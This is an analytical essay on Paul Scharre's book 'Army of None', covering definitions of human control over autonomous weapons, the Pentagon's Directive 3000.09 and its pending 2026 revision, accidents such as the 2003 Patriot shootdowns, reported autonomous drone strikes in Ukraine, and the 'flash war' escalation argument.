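# Paul Scharre's "Army of None" and the analysis of autonomous weapons

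## The book, its author and its three kinds of human control

*Army of None: Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War* is a 2018 book by Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, about weapons that, once activated, search for, select and attack targets that no human has individually chosen. A few such weapons have existed for decades. Scharre examines what would happen if armed forces built many more: how the weapons would fail, whether they could escalate a crisis too quickly for anyone to stop it, and which limits states might accept.

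Scharre served as an infantryman in the US Army's 75th Ranger Regiment, with several tours in Iraq and Afghanistan, and then worked on policy at the Pentagon from 2008 to 2013. There he led the group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Washington think tank that later employed him, noted this role when it released *NOTEWORTHY*, his 2023 commentary on the policy. The book's definitions largely match the Pentagon's, but because Scharre helped shape both, the match is not independent support for either.

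The book has six parts. Scharre begins with what autonomy is and which weapons already have it, then looks at what the Pentagon, other states and hobbyists are building. The middle of the book deals with accidents and with conflict at machine speed, in stock markets and computer networks as well as on battlefields. The rest covers law, ethics and arms control. Scharre works more like a reporter than an academic political scientist. He interviewed defence officials, engineers, lawyers and campaigners for a ban, and visited test sites and the Navy's training centre for its Aegis ship defence system. He also reconstructed failures in detail, including those of the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

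### Three meanings of one word

The book's vocabulary goes back to *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, an article Scharre published three years earlier, in 2015. He observed that the phrase "autonomous robot" makes one listener think of a vacuum cleaner and another of the Terminator, and that the many attempts to rank machines by "levels of autonomy" rarely agree. He attributed this to people using the word "autonomy" for three separate things.

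People who call a machine autonomous may mean its relationship to the person in charge, which depends on whether the machine waits for approval, runs under supervision, or runs with nobody able to step in. They may mean how complicated the machine is, from a mechanical thermostat, through software that follows rules, to systems that learn and behave in ways nobody could predict by inspecting their code. Or they may mean the task the machine does on its own. A self-driving car finds its own way to an address, but a passenger picks the address, so the car is autonomous only in driving.

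A machine's task, its complexity and the degree of human control over it can each vary independently, and much of the book relies on this. Scharre illustrates it with a toaster and a landmine. Both work by simple mechanical switches and run without human involvement once somebody has set them, so they match in complexity and human control. They differ only in their task, which is what makes the landmine lethal.

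Conversely, a very sophisticated machine can be under close human control. The US Air Force is developing collaborative combat aircraft, drones that fly themselves alongside crewed jets. A human pilot flying with them still oversees any use of force, according to Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. (Michael Horowitz is a University of Pennsylvania political scientist who worked in the Pentagon office that later rewrote Scharre's directive.) Such an aircraft is vastly more capable than a mine but less autonomous when it comes to killing. CNAS (2015) told diplomats at the UN talks on autonomous weapons that a very intelligent system can still have a human in the loop.

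Scharre concluded that "full autonomy" is a meaningless term, since no machine will do every military task by itself. He still called a machine "fully autonomous" if nobody could intervene in its work. This usage is harmless if the writer also names the task, but people who quote the phrase often forget to do so.

### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting, and the three kinds of human control differ in where the person stands.

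With a human in the loop, the machine stops and waits for a person before it continues. A navigation app works this way if it finds a quicker route but keeps to the old one until the driver taps "accept". So does a guided bomb that steers itself onto a bridge after a person has chosen the target. Scharre also calls this arrangement semi-autonomous.

With a human on the loop, which Scharre calls supervised autonomy, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Adaptive cruise control is an everyday example, provided the driver is paying attention. A military example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980. Horowitz explains that an operator normally controls it directly but can switch it to an automatic mode when more missiles are coming in than a person can track.

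When a human is out of the loop, the machine acts and no person can intervene in time. A thermostat in an empty house is fully autonomous in this sense, and so is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that searches for and attacks radars.

A human supervises a weapon, or is "on the loop", only if there is enough time to stop it. Half a minute is enough, but half a second is, for practical purposes, too short. A supervised drone can also become fully autonomous in mid-flight, with no change to the drone itself, if an enemy jams its radio link. Whether a human is "on" or "out of" the loop therefore depends on the pace of the fight and the state of communications, as well as on the weapon's design.

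Supervised defensive systems are common. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015), Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that used them to protect bases and vehicles from attacks too sudden for humans to react to. In the book, Scharre gives a 2018 figure of more than 30 countries, which covers only defensive systems of this kind.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

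Many ordinary weapons automate parts of an attack. Scharre and Horowitz list identifying, tracking and ranking targets, timing the shot, homing in and detonating. If any of these were enough to make a weapon autonomous, most modern arsenals would qualify. In the book, Scharre sets a stricter test, which requires the weapon to complete the whole cycle of searching for a target, deciding to attack it and attacking it. The weapon can "decide" without anything like thought, by matching a sensor reading to a stored description.

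A homing missile does not count as a fully autonomous weapon, because a person chooses its target. A pilot picks out an enemy aircraft and fires, and the missile follows it. The homing itself is fully autonomous, and many such missiles cannot be called back after launch. Some missiles find their target only after launch, so the crew's procedures matter. The crew fires at a place and time where the missile's seeker should detect only the aircraft or ships they intend to hit, and the missile has little time or room to look for anything else.

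Aegis links the radars and missiles of US cruisers and destroyers, and the mode its crew selects determines whether it counts as an autonomous weapon. In its more restrained modes, a person approves each launch. In Auto-Special mode, the ship fires at any incoming object that meets criteria the crew entered beforehand. This makes it a supervised autonomous weapon, because the machine runs the whole engagement cycle while the crew watches and can stop the firing.

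The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* criticizes the Pentagon's definitions, which resemble Scharre's, because many existing weapons fit several categories depending on their mode. This causes commanders little trouble because they control the mode. It does make treaties hard to draft, since an inspector can count launchers but cannot see which mode a crew will use in wartime.

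The Harpy fully qualifies as an autonomous weapon. It is a loitering munition, a flying weapon that circles an area looking for a target and destroys itself in the attack. An operator sets the area and the range of radio frequencies. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), the Harpy can then circle for up to nine hours and dive on a radar that nobody has individually chosen. CEPA adds that the weapon is still predictable, because a human fixed the rules and the Harpy cannot learn new ones. The result is less predictable than the rules, because it depends on who switches on a transmitter during those nine hours, which the operator may not know.

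This disagreement reflects a choice about which feature should define an autonomous weapon. An essay at Just Security, a law and policy site, described two sensible places to draw the line. The broader definition covers every weapon that attacks targets no person specifically chose, however crude its electronics, and so includes the Harpy. The narrower one covers only weapons with some higher degree of reasoning. The essay called the broader definition clearer, and it is, because one can find out whether a person picked the target, whereas nobody has settled how much "reasoning" a circuit must do to count.

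Scharre and Horowitz also argued that a definition covering large numbers of weapons already in service is almost certainly wrong, because it misses what future autonomy would add. This constraint excludes homing missiles. It also takes current military practice as its starting point, which readers who think some existing weapons already leave too much to the machine have no reason to accept.

### What the Pentagon's policy requires

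The directive that Scharre helped to write dates from November 2012. It defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further ...", as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. Its stated purpose was to reduce the likelihood and harm of unintended engagements, meaning attacks on people or objects that the operators did not mean to hit.

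The directive has three main requirements. Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons must perform reliably in realistic tests. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. Non-lethal systems and supervised systems that defend ships and bases are exempt from this review. The directive does not cover mines.

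The policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials, think tanks and foreign leaders often say it does. Horowitz wrote in 2025 that the phrase does not appear in the document and that the omission was intentional. The policy also does not ban any type of autonomous weapon or restrict research and prototypes. It requires an informed human decision before the use of force, and that decision can come well before the shot. Horowitz gives the example of a future air-to-air missile that flies beyond radio contact, finds a target with image-recognition software and cannot be overruled. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, so humans exercise judgment even though no one is in the loop at the end.

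Horowitz would drop the language of loops because it suggests a continuous supervision that even today's guided missiles lack. He has a point about missiles, but without the loop terms it would be harder to say what a given weapon leaves to the machine. Scharre's "in", "on" and "out of" the loop describe who does what during an attack, while the directive's "appropriate human judgment" is a flexible rule about what is acceptable. According to Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the United States told the UN in 2016 that the rule was deliberately vague because the right amount of judgment varies with the setting.

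The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. Department rules called for a review after ten years, and Horowitz cites two further reasons: the war in Ukraine had shown how badly jamming impairs remotely piloted drones, and weapons that were science fiction in 2012 had become feasible. The revision kept the directive's basic structure but tied AI-enabled weapons to the U.S. Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI. Breaking Defense reported that a new working group took on the senior reviews. Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the added design constraints and review requirements improvements but called some changes to definitions and terms problematic.

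A further revision is now due. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Donald Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. He asked for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers", and also for reliable and controllable systems. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Read strictly, this definition would rule out Horowitz's missile, which nobody can correct after launch, though the White House seems unlikely to have intended this.

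Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that 90 days left room for proper analysis. In a June letter, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops by mistake. The Pentagon's public answers did not clear up much. A defence official told reporters that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Horowitz, who worked on the directive's current text, says it contains no such requirement.

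No published update to the directive had turned up by early December 2026. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a text without releasing it. Meanwhile, the organisation that will use these weapons is growing. A Pentagon memo of 30 November set October 2027 as the date for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating. Vincent's (2026) report on the memo, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, does not mention a revised directive.

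### The 2026 dispute over definitions

The pending revision has reopened the question of what the directive should cover. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, another former Pentagon adviser, argue that people should ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous. People use the same words for a cruise missile that can fly without GPS and a robot that decides for itself whom to kill. Horowitz and Kahn write that this confusion contributed to the 2026 rupture between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. They judge autonomy by how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and attacking targets, which depends on both its technology and how people choose to use it.

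A scale of discretion is hard to fault as a description, and it fits Scharre's insistence that a weapon's label depends on the task, but it is incomplete as a basis for rules. The Pentagon has to decide whether a particular weapon goes to senior review, so the scale still needs a cut-off. The argument about where to put it would look much like the old argument about definitions.

Noah Tan would keep the existing categories and tighten them. Tan thinks the weak spot is the rule that a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" chosen by a person. The Pentagon gives examples, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but does not say how tightly bounded a group must be. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones may now search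 the area for single tanks that presumably belonged to the formation, they have begun to select targets themselves, and a semi-autonomous attack has become an autonomous one without anyone deciding that it should. Tanks under threat do scatter, and neither Scharre's test nor the directive settles the case.

In *Defining Autonomy*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose a wider definition of autonomous weapons. They argue against focusing on the drone because the choice of what to strike is moving into software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs many drones at once. Ukraine's battlefield system Delta, which volunteers began in 2016 as a digital map, already coordinates forces that use hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Bondar and Mande would therefore count any "agent" as an autonomous weapon system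 if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it sits inside a munition or runs as the software commanding one. Unlike campaigners against autonomous weapons, they want to speed up American adoption.

Horowitz and Kahn, whose article came out later, in October 2026, disagree with part of this. They write that software that recommends targets to a headquarters is not a weapon system, because people review the recommendations and pass the chosen targets to whoever operates the weapons. The two pairs may disagree less about today's systems than it seems, since software that only recommends does not meet Bondar and Mande's formal definition either. But Bondar and Mande also say that any agent whose actions can lead to a kill would fall under the directive, a far broader standard that could include the software Horowitz and Kahn leave out.

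The CSIS paper also shows that specialists still use the word "autonomous" inconsistently. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Both statements can be true only if the first refers to a machine that plans a whole mission and the second to one that finds and hits a target unaided. By Scharre's test, which depends only on who searched, who decided and who attacked, the Harpy was fully autonomous long before either statement was written.

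## How autonomous weapons fail and how much harm follows

The book's account of accidents develops one that Scharre published two years earlier. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) set law and ethics aside and asked only whether armed forces could use autonomous weapons safely. He granted that such a weapon would work properly and lawfully under most conditions, but was concerned about the rest.

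For Scharre, an autonomous system fails when it stops behaving as its operator intended. Risk combines the probability of that loss of control with its consequences. An operator can reduce the risk by predicting where the system will fail and not using it there, or by stepping in once it has failed.

Complexity makes a system's behavior harder to predict. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of software, and 0.1 to 0.5 after very rigorous testing. The F-35 fighter runs on more than 20 million lines, so even the lowest of those rates would leave about 2,000 errors. Most would presumably be harmless. But when eight F-22 fighters first crossed the International Date Line, a software error that testing had missed shut down all their onboard computers.

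### Damage potential

If an autonomous system behaves in a way people didn't predict, the harm depends on how much it can do before a person corrects or stops it, which Scharre calls its damage potential. For a weapon, this grows with the hazard of the task (a 2,000-pound bomb is more hazardous than a taser), the time before anyone can step in, the speed of attack, the ammunition carried and the area covered. A software flaw in one weapon is also likely to exist in every identical one, so a military has to add up the damage that all of them could do at once.

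Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars: the HARM, an American missile that homes in on radar signals; the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition; and two hypothetical drones. He supposes that all four use the same faulty seeker, which mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | Who picks the target | Time in the air | Wrong targets it could hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | A person, before launch | About 4.5 minutes | One, close to the intended radar |
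| Harpy | The weapon | Over 2.5 hours | One, anywhere in its search area |
| Drone needing approval | A person, for each strike | Long enough to search a wide area | One, before the person can refuse the next strike |
| Fully autonomous drone | The drone | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

The Harpy can search about 33 times as long as the HARM (150 minutes against 4.5), or 120 times as long if it can fly for the nine hours that CEPA gives. In that time it comes across far more things that a faulty seeker could hit. These ratios don't measure how much likelier the Harpy is to hit the wrong thing, which also depends on what is in the area. The person launching a Harpy also knows less, because they can only judge the radars in the area in general, whereas a HARM operator can consider whether a particular radar stands among houses.

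The drone that needs human approval roams as widely as the Harpy and has the same bad seeker, but Scharre rates its damage potential as low as the HARM's because a person can stop it after the first mistake. This assumes that the person has enough information to notice the mistake and doesn't simply approve whatever appears on the screen.

The comparison also holds the fault constant, but faults would vary between real weapons. Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control. It could then do less harm on average but much more in its worst failures, when a whole fleet makes the same error. He thinks people are safer in this respect because they vary, so thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way.

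### Normal accidents and the Patriot

The high damage potential of autonomous weapons matters because, Scharre argues, they will eventually fail. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used "normal accident" for a failure that is rare but eventually inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of such a system affect one another in ways that nobody foresaw (complexity), and one failure sets off the next before people can react (tight coupling).

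The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve in their line closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. Then a pressure valve stuck open and its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

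Scharre's military example is the Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 24 March, a Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which would have been heading for the battery's radar. (The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Machine Failing* (2024), gives the date as 23 March.) An electronic identification system should have marked the jet as friendly, but it performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The battery was set to fire only with human approval, and the crew had about a minute to decide. The operator accepted the computer's classification and authorised the shot, which killed both airmen.

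Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch. According to John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), they kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the supposed target, locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Investigators never fully established why it locked on to that aircraft, though Hawley thinks the aircraft was simply in the wrong place. The precaution adopted after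 the first accident contributed to the second, much as Perrow's theory would lead one to expect.

The two shootdowns made up 18% of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the invasion, a rate Army investigators called unacceptable. Ding counts three incidents in 12, because he includes the case of an American F-16 that destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked on to it. The rate looks tiny when measured against the opportunities for error. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties with 60 Patriot batteries in the field, and a Pentagon advisory panel put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions.

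Even an error rate that would probably be considered safe can make a shootdown likely over millions of observations. If each observation carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of a shootdown, the chance of at least one in *n* observations would be 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, which is 63% for one million observations and 95% for three million. Pairing every battery once with every sortie gives 2.46 million observations and a 91% chance. This calculation is purely illustrative because the error rate is made up, no battery saw every sortie, some saw the same aircraft many times, and real errors cluster when they share a cause.

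### What the people added

People were in charge both times the Patriots fired on friendly aircraft, which weakens the argument that people make weapons safer. Scharre replies that those people prevented more shootdowns. The Patriot could not detect that it had hit a friendly aircraft, so without supervision it could have kept firing. The causes of the Tornado shootdown were still present the next day, when the Patriot locked on to the F-16, and Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly planes in training.

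The reply is right, except about who deserves the credit. The commanders' first correction, the standby order, did not prevent the second shootdown. On Hawley's account, the danger ended when the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The fail-safe was a headquarters with time to think, and a headquarters could also ground a fleet of fully autonomous weapons once it learned of the problem. Human control over each shot helps by limiting how much harm is done before then. The Air Force's decision also largely took the Patriot out of the fight, and it was lucky that no more ballistic missiles came.

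Army researchers blamed the crews' behaviour on automation bias, an uncritical trust in the machine's reports. Hawley traces it to the aftermath of the 1991 Gulf War, when a complacent Army gave its Patriot crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. The general in charge of air defence training asked him how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley came to doubt that anyone can do this reliably. He argues that a poorly trained crew makes an automated weapon fully automated in practice, regardless of the rules.

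Automation bias also weakens Scharre's point about human variety, because soldiers who have all learned to trust the same system will tend to make the same mistake.

Scharre separates three roles a person can have in an attack. An essential operator is someone without whom the weapon doesn't work. A moral agent judges whether the attack is justified. A fail-safe stops the weapon if it malfunctions or circumstances change. He illustrates all three with an American F-15E crew over Serbia in April 1999, who were using a bomb's camera to steer it towards a suspected radar. Twelve seconds before impact the picture sharpened, and they saw what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the weapons officer said he was ditching the bomb in a field. A satellite-guided bomb would not have needed him as an operator, but he could still have filled the other two roles if he had been able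 to watch the target and call off the attack. The Patriot operator who approved the shot at the Tornado nominally had both of those roles.

### Centaurs and fast chess

Scharre's remedy is to let machines operate the weapons while people serve as moral agents and fail-safes. He calls this "centaur" teaming, after a form of chess in which a person and a computer play together. His best military example is C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells over American bases. Its software marks off a protected zone around every friendly aircraft more reliably than a person could, and an operator confirms each target before the gun fires. This check keeps one bad shot from leading straight to the next, much as circuit breakers halt trading in a stock market.

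The chess analogy is weaker. Scharre concedes in a footnote that when players have only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the person adds nothing and may introduce errors. The Patriot crew facing the Tornado had about a minute. Scharre expected this time limit to rise as computers improved, until people added nothing however much time they had. Chess programs have become much stronger since 2016, so the comparison now counts against his argument.

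Centaur teaming, in which people and machines make decisions together, can help in war even if it doesn't in chess. A chess program has complete information about the board, and the rules never change. In war, a person may know something that isn't in the software, such as the route allied jets are taking home. That is a good reason to keep a person involved, provided they have such knowledge and enough time to use it. Scharre accepts that defence against a mass of incoming missiles may leave too little time, and in that case he would settle for human supervision.

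### Aegis and the software explanation

Teaming therefore depends heavily on training. The 2016 report's model was the US Navy's submarine force, which lost 16 boats outside combat between 1915 and 1963 and only one after it began a strict safety programme. In the book, Scharre describes the Navy's Aegis crews, who test their rules for automatic firing in advance and can physically disable the ship's weapons with a key-operated switch. He thinks they differed from the Patriot crews of 2003 mainly in attitude. The Aegis crews he met used automation to carry out decisions they had already made, whereas the Patriot crews relied on the machine's classification instead of deciding for themselves.

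Navy ships have also shot down aircraft by mistake. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, though both aviators survived. The worst case was on 3 July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Aegis correctly showed that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them and took it for an Iranian fighter. Scharre treats this as the opposite of the Patriot cases, because the people were wrong and relying more on the machine might have saved the passengers.

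Ding argues that this kind of explanation starts too late, because many such accidents begin years earlier, when the military buys software through a "waterfall" process. Contractors settle the design first, and the people who will use the software try it out only near the end, when changes are too expensive. The altitudes from Aegis were accurate, but its display had no indicator of how they were changing. In combat, operators had to compare readings taken at different times to work out whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had fought for such an indicator in the 1970s and lost. The Navy's 153-page investigation never mentions RCA, though it mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times.

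Ding makes a similar case about the Patriot. Pilots and operators already knew that its identification system was poor, and tests had shown that it could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. An accident with known causes that somebody could have fixed is not "normal" in Perrow's sense. This argument fits the Tornado shootdown well but the F/A-18 shootdown less well, and Ding accepts that Perrow's theory suits the F/A-18 case better. His positive example is also weak. Air Force software developed with constant user feedback worked well in the 2021 Kabul airlift, but that was a single 17-day operation, and the software planned flights rather than choosing targets.

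If Ding is right, armed forces could prevent more of these accidents than Scharre's word "inevitable" suggests. Better purchasing would lower the probability of failure but not the damage potential, because it does not stop a weapon that has already gone wrong.

### Two reported cases in Ukraine

Scharre's anti-radar drones were hypothetical. Since June 2026, news reports have described two attacks in Ukraine in which machines apparently selected the targets and people died.

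The earlier attack was a Ukrainian test in about mid-2024. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) made it public, based on an account from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. Ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut and switched to an AI mode that was supposed to find and attack any target within a set area. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town just west of Bakhmut.

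If the description is accurate, these were autonomous weapons by Scharre's test, since nobody picked the individual targets. It is less certain that they killed anyone. Drones with human pilots flew over afterwards and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), and it was inferred that the autonomous drones had killed them. Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in the story, since he sells drones and, as Small Wars Journal notes, wants Ukraine to relax its rules against fully autonomous targeting.

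In 2016 Scharre called the military value of autonomous weapons against people "questionable, at best". He reasoned that where an enemy jams communications, the targets worth attacking are radars, launchers and airfields. The war in Ukraine has weakened this argument, because both sides use small drones to hunt individual soldiers under heavy jamming. His warning about civilians still applies, because a drone ordered to attack anything in an area would also attack a civilian who had wandered into it.

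There is more evidence for the Russian strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times investigated it, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the findings. The drone was one of about six Molniyas, cheap Russian attack drones, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Wreckage from the attacks on the city contained cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. Ukrainian experts said that the software contained terrain images for navigation and showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Ukrainian specialists and officials, who belong to one side of the war, interpreted the code.

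The evidence that no one was flying the drone at the end is fairly strong, but it is less clear how much the drone chose. Investigators believe that an operator sent it to a specific place, such as the petrol station, and that it then picked something there to hit, such as a propane tank. Whether the drone chose its target therefore depends on whether the target was the station or the tank. Noah Tan found the same gap in the definitions with his scattered tanks.

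The drone apparently did not decide to attack the three people either. It hit a wall and exploded before reaching its target, scattering fragments around the area, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026). Castellanos-Jankiewicz also writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (2026) that it failed to clear a building. A drone with a pilot can hit a wall too, and people sent this explosive to a petrol station in a city. But because the drone had no antenna, no one had any chance to see the wall or the bystanders and steer away, as the F-15E crew did over Serbia.

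Each Molniya carries a single warhead and can make only one such mistake, so its damage potential is low. But the Russians launched these drones in waves. If every drone in a wave runs the same software, they all have the same faults, and nobody can call them back. Ukraine said that Russia had been testing the drones over Zaporizhzhia since May, and Ukraine is running its own trials of AI target selection in Crimea, Meduza reports, with no known deaths so far.

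## How machine speed could escalate a crisis: the flash war argument

The mistakes in Iraq and Ukraine killed allies and bystanders. In a standoff between two rivals, a similar mistake by one side could hit the other's forces, and the other side might have automated weapons too. Scharre uses the term "flash war" for the escalation that could follow, in which the two sides' automated systems react to each other faster than people can intervene.

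The flash war argument starts with rivals automating because reacting faster gives them an advantage. Each keeps its software secret, so neither can test its machines against the other's. In a crisis, the machines then interact in circumstances that no engineer has tested. One of them does something its owners didn't intend, the other responds as programmed, and the fight escalates before any leader understands it.

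The pressure to automate is easy to document. In a 2018 slide presentation, *Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War*, Scharre quoted Robert Work, who asked in 2016, as deputy secretary of defense, how the United States would respond if rivals' "Terminators" made decisions faster, even bad ones. According to Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, a January 2026 Pentagon memo called for AI agents in everything from campaign planning to carrying out strikes. Hiebert also cites Georgetown University researchers who found that the Chinese military was prototyping AI to identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. None of these examples shows that a government has given up human approval of attacks.

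The later steps are more speculative. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* asserts that nobody could ever test or truly foresee how two opposing swarms would interact. "Ever" is too strong, since armed forces can simulate an enemy swarm, although they would have to guess how it behaves.

"Flash war" also covers outcomes that differ greatly in seriousness. An accidental first shot takes only one faulty or badly instructed machine. Drones already stray. In 2017 a US Army Shadow flew more than 600 miles after its operators lost control of it. A rapid exchange of fire also requires an opponent whose machines return fire automatically. A war becomes hard to stop only if leaders are unable to recall their weapons or unwilling to back down. As a precedent, Scharre cites the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought after their governments had signed a peace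 treaty, because the news took six weeks to arrive.

### The flash crash of 2010

Scharre's main evidence that fast machines can produce a runaway process comes from the stock market. At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, the Kansas fund manager Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its software split the sale into small orders and sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time.

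High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. The resales raised the trading volume, so the software following the 9% rule sold faster. In one 14-second period, the traders' programs traded 27,000 contracts. Those trades alone would have prompted the sale of about 2,400 more contracts under the rule, although few buyers wanted to keep them.

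By 2:45 the Dow Jones index had lost nearly 10%. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then halted E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices rapidly recovered. More than 20,000 trades had gone through at absurd prices, as low as a penny and as high as $100,000.

This is largely the official explanation, which Scharre described in 2016 as highly disputed. US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, who later admitted using software to place large orders and cancel them before anyone could accept them. But Sarao's program was reportedly off during the steepest part of the fall, and independent researchers point to several causes. These accounts agree that automated trading made the crash worse, and the argument about war depends only on that finding.

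Even a slow process can run away. Two booksellers' programs once drove the price of a biology book on Amazon to $23,698,655.93. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its own at 1.270589 times the first's, so each daily round multiplied the price by about 1.27. At that rate, a book costing $135 would pass $23 million in 51 days. A person could have stopped this on any day, but nobody was paying attention.

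### No referee, but slower weapons

Stock exchanges limit such damage with circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically. US markets pause if the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close, and shut for the day at 20%. Since 2012, exchanges have also paused trading in an individual stock for five minutes if its price stays outside a band around its recent average for more than 15 seconds. Small crashes still happen, and on one day in August 2015 more than 1,200 circuit breakers tripped.

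A circuit breaker works because one authority can stop every trader at once. No one has that power in war, as Scharre pointed out in 2016 and again in Foreign Policy (2018). A commander can halt only one side's weapons, which may leave that side exposed. Exchanges also cancelled many of the mistaken trades made in the flash crash of May 2010, but the sinking of a ship cannot be reversed.

But physical limits constrain runaway machines more in war than in a stock market. Bradford Tousley, a director at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, liked the comparison between the two but told Scharre he wasn't worried about a flash war, because even a hypersonic weapon might need 20 minutes to fly 700 miles. Weapons also run out of ammunition. In 2012, a malfunctioning program at the trading firm Knight Capital made 4 million trades in 45 minutes, far more than the number of missiles any warship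 carries.

Scharre conceded much of this in a May 2018 Carnegie Council talk, also titled *Army of None*. He said a flash war between physical weapons was "probably not that plausible" because people could at least begin to react. He worried more about cyberspace, where programs interact in milliseconds.

But distance does not protect forces that operate close together, as rival ships and aircraft often do in a crisis. At the average speed in Tousley's example, a missile covers ten miles in 17 seconds.

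Commanders can also refuse to let machines fire. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 shows why they might want to. President Kennedy's advisers agreed in advance to attack if anyone shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba. When one was shot down, they thought it might have been an accident and held back. A weapon programmed with the agreed response would have attacked, even if it was working exactly as designed. Leaders are poor at predicting what they will want in a situation they have never faced, and better software doesn't solve that.

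### Two patrol boats

Suppose two states claim the same stretch of sea, and each patrols it with an uncrewed boat programmed to return fire. The boats are about two miles apart, so a shell takes perhaps four seconds to arrive. Boat A's software mistakes a flare from boat B for gunfire.

With people in the loop, boat A needs its operator's permission to shoot. If the operator recognises the flare, or is unsure and waits, boat A doesn't fire. But an operator who trusts the software too much may approve the shot, as the Patriot operator did in 2003. Boat B's operator would then see real gunfire and have good reason to approve return fire. Human approval therefore helps most before the first shot.

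With people on the loop, boat A fires immediately unless someone stops it. If its operator needs ten seconds to understand what is happening, boat B will already have been shooting back for six seconds. The operator can stop only boat A, which would then no longer defend itself while the enemy could keep shooting at it.

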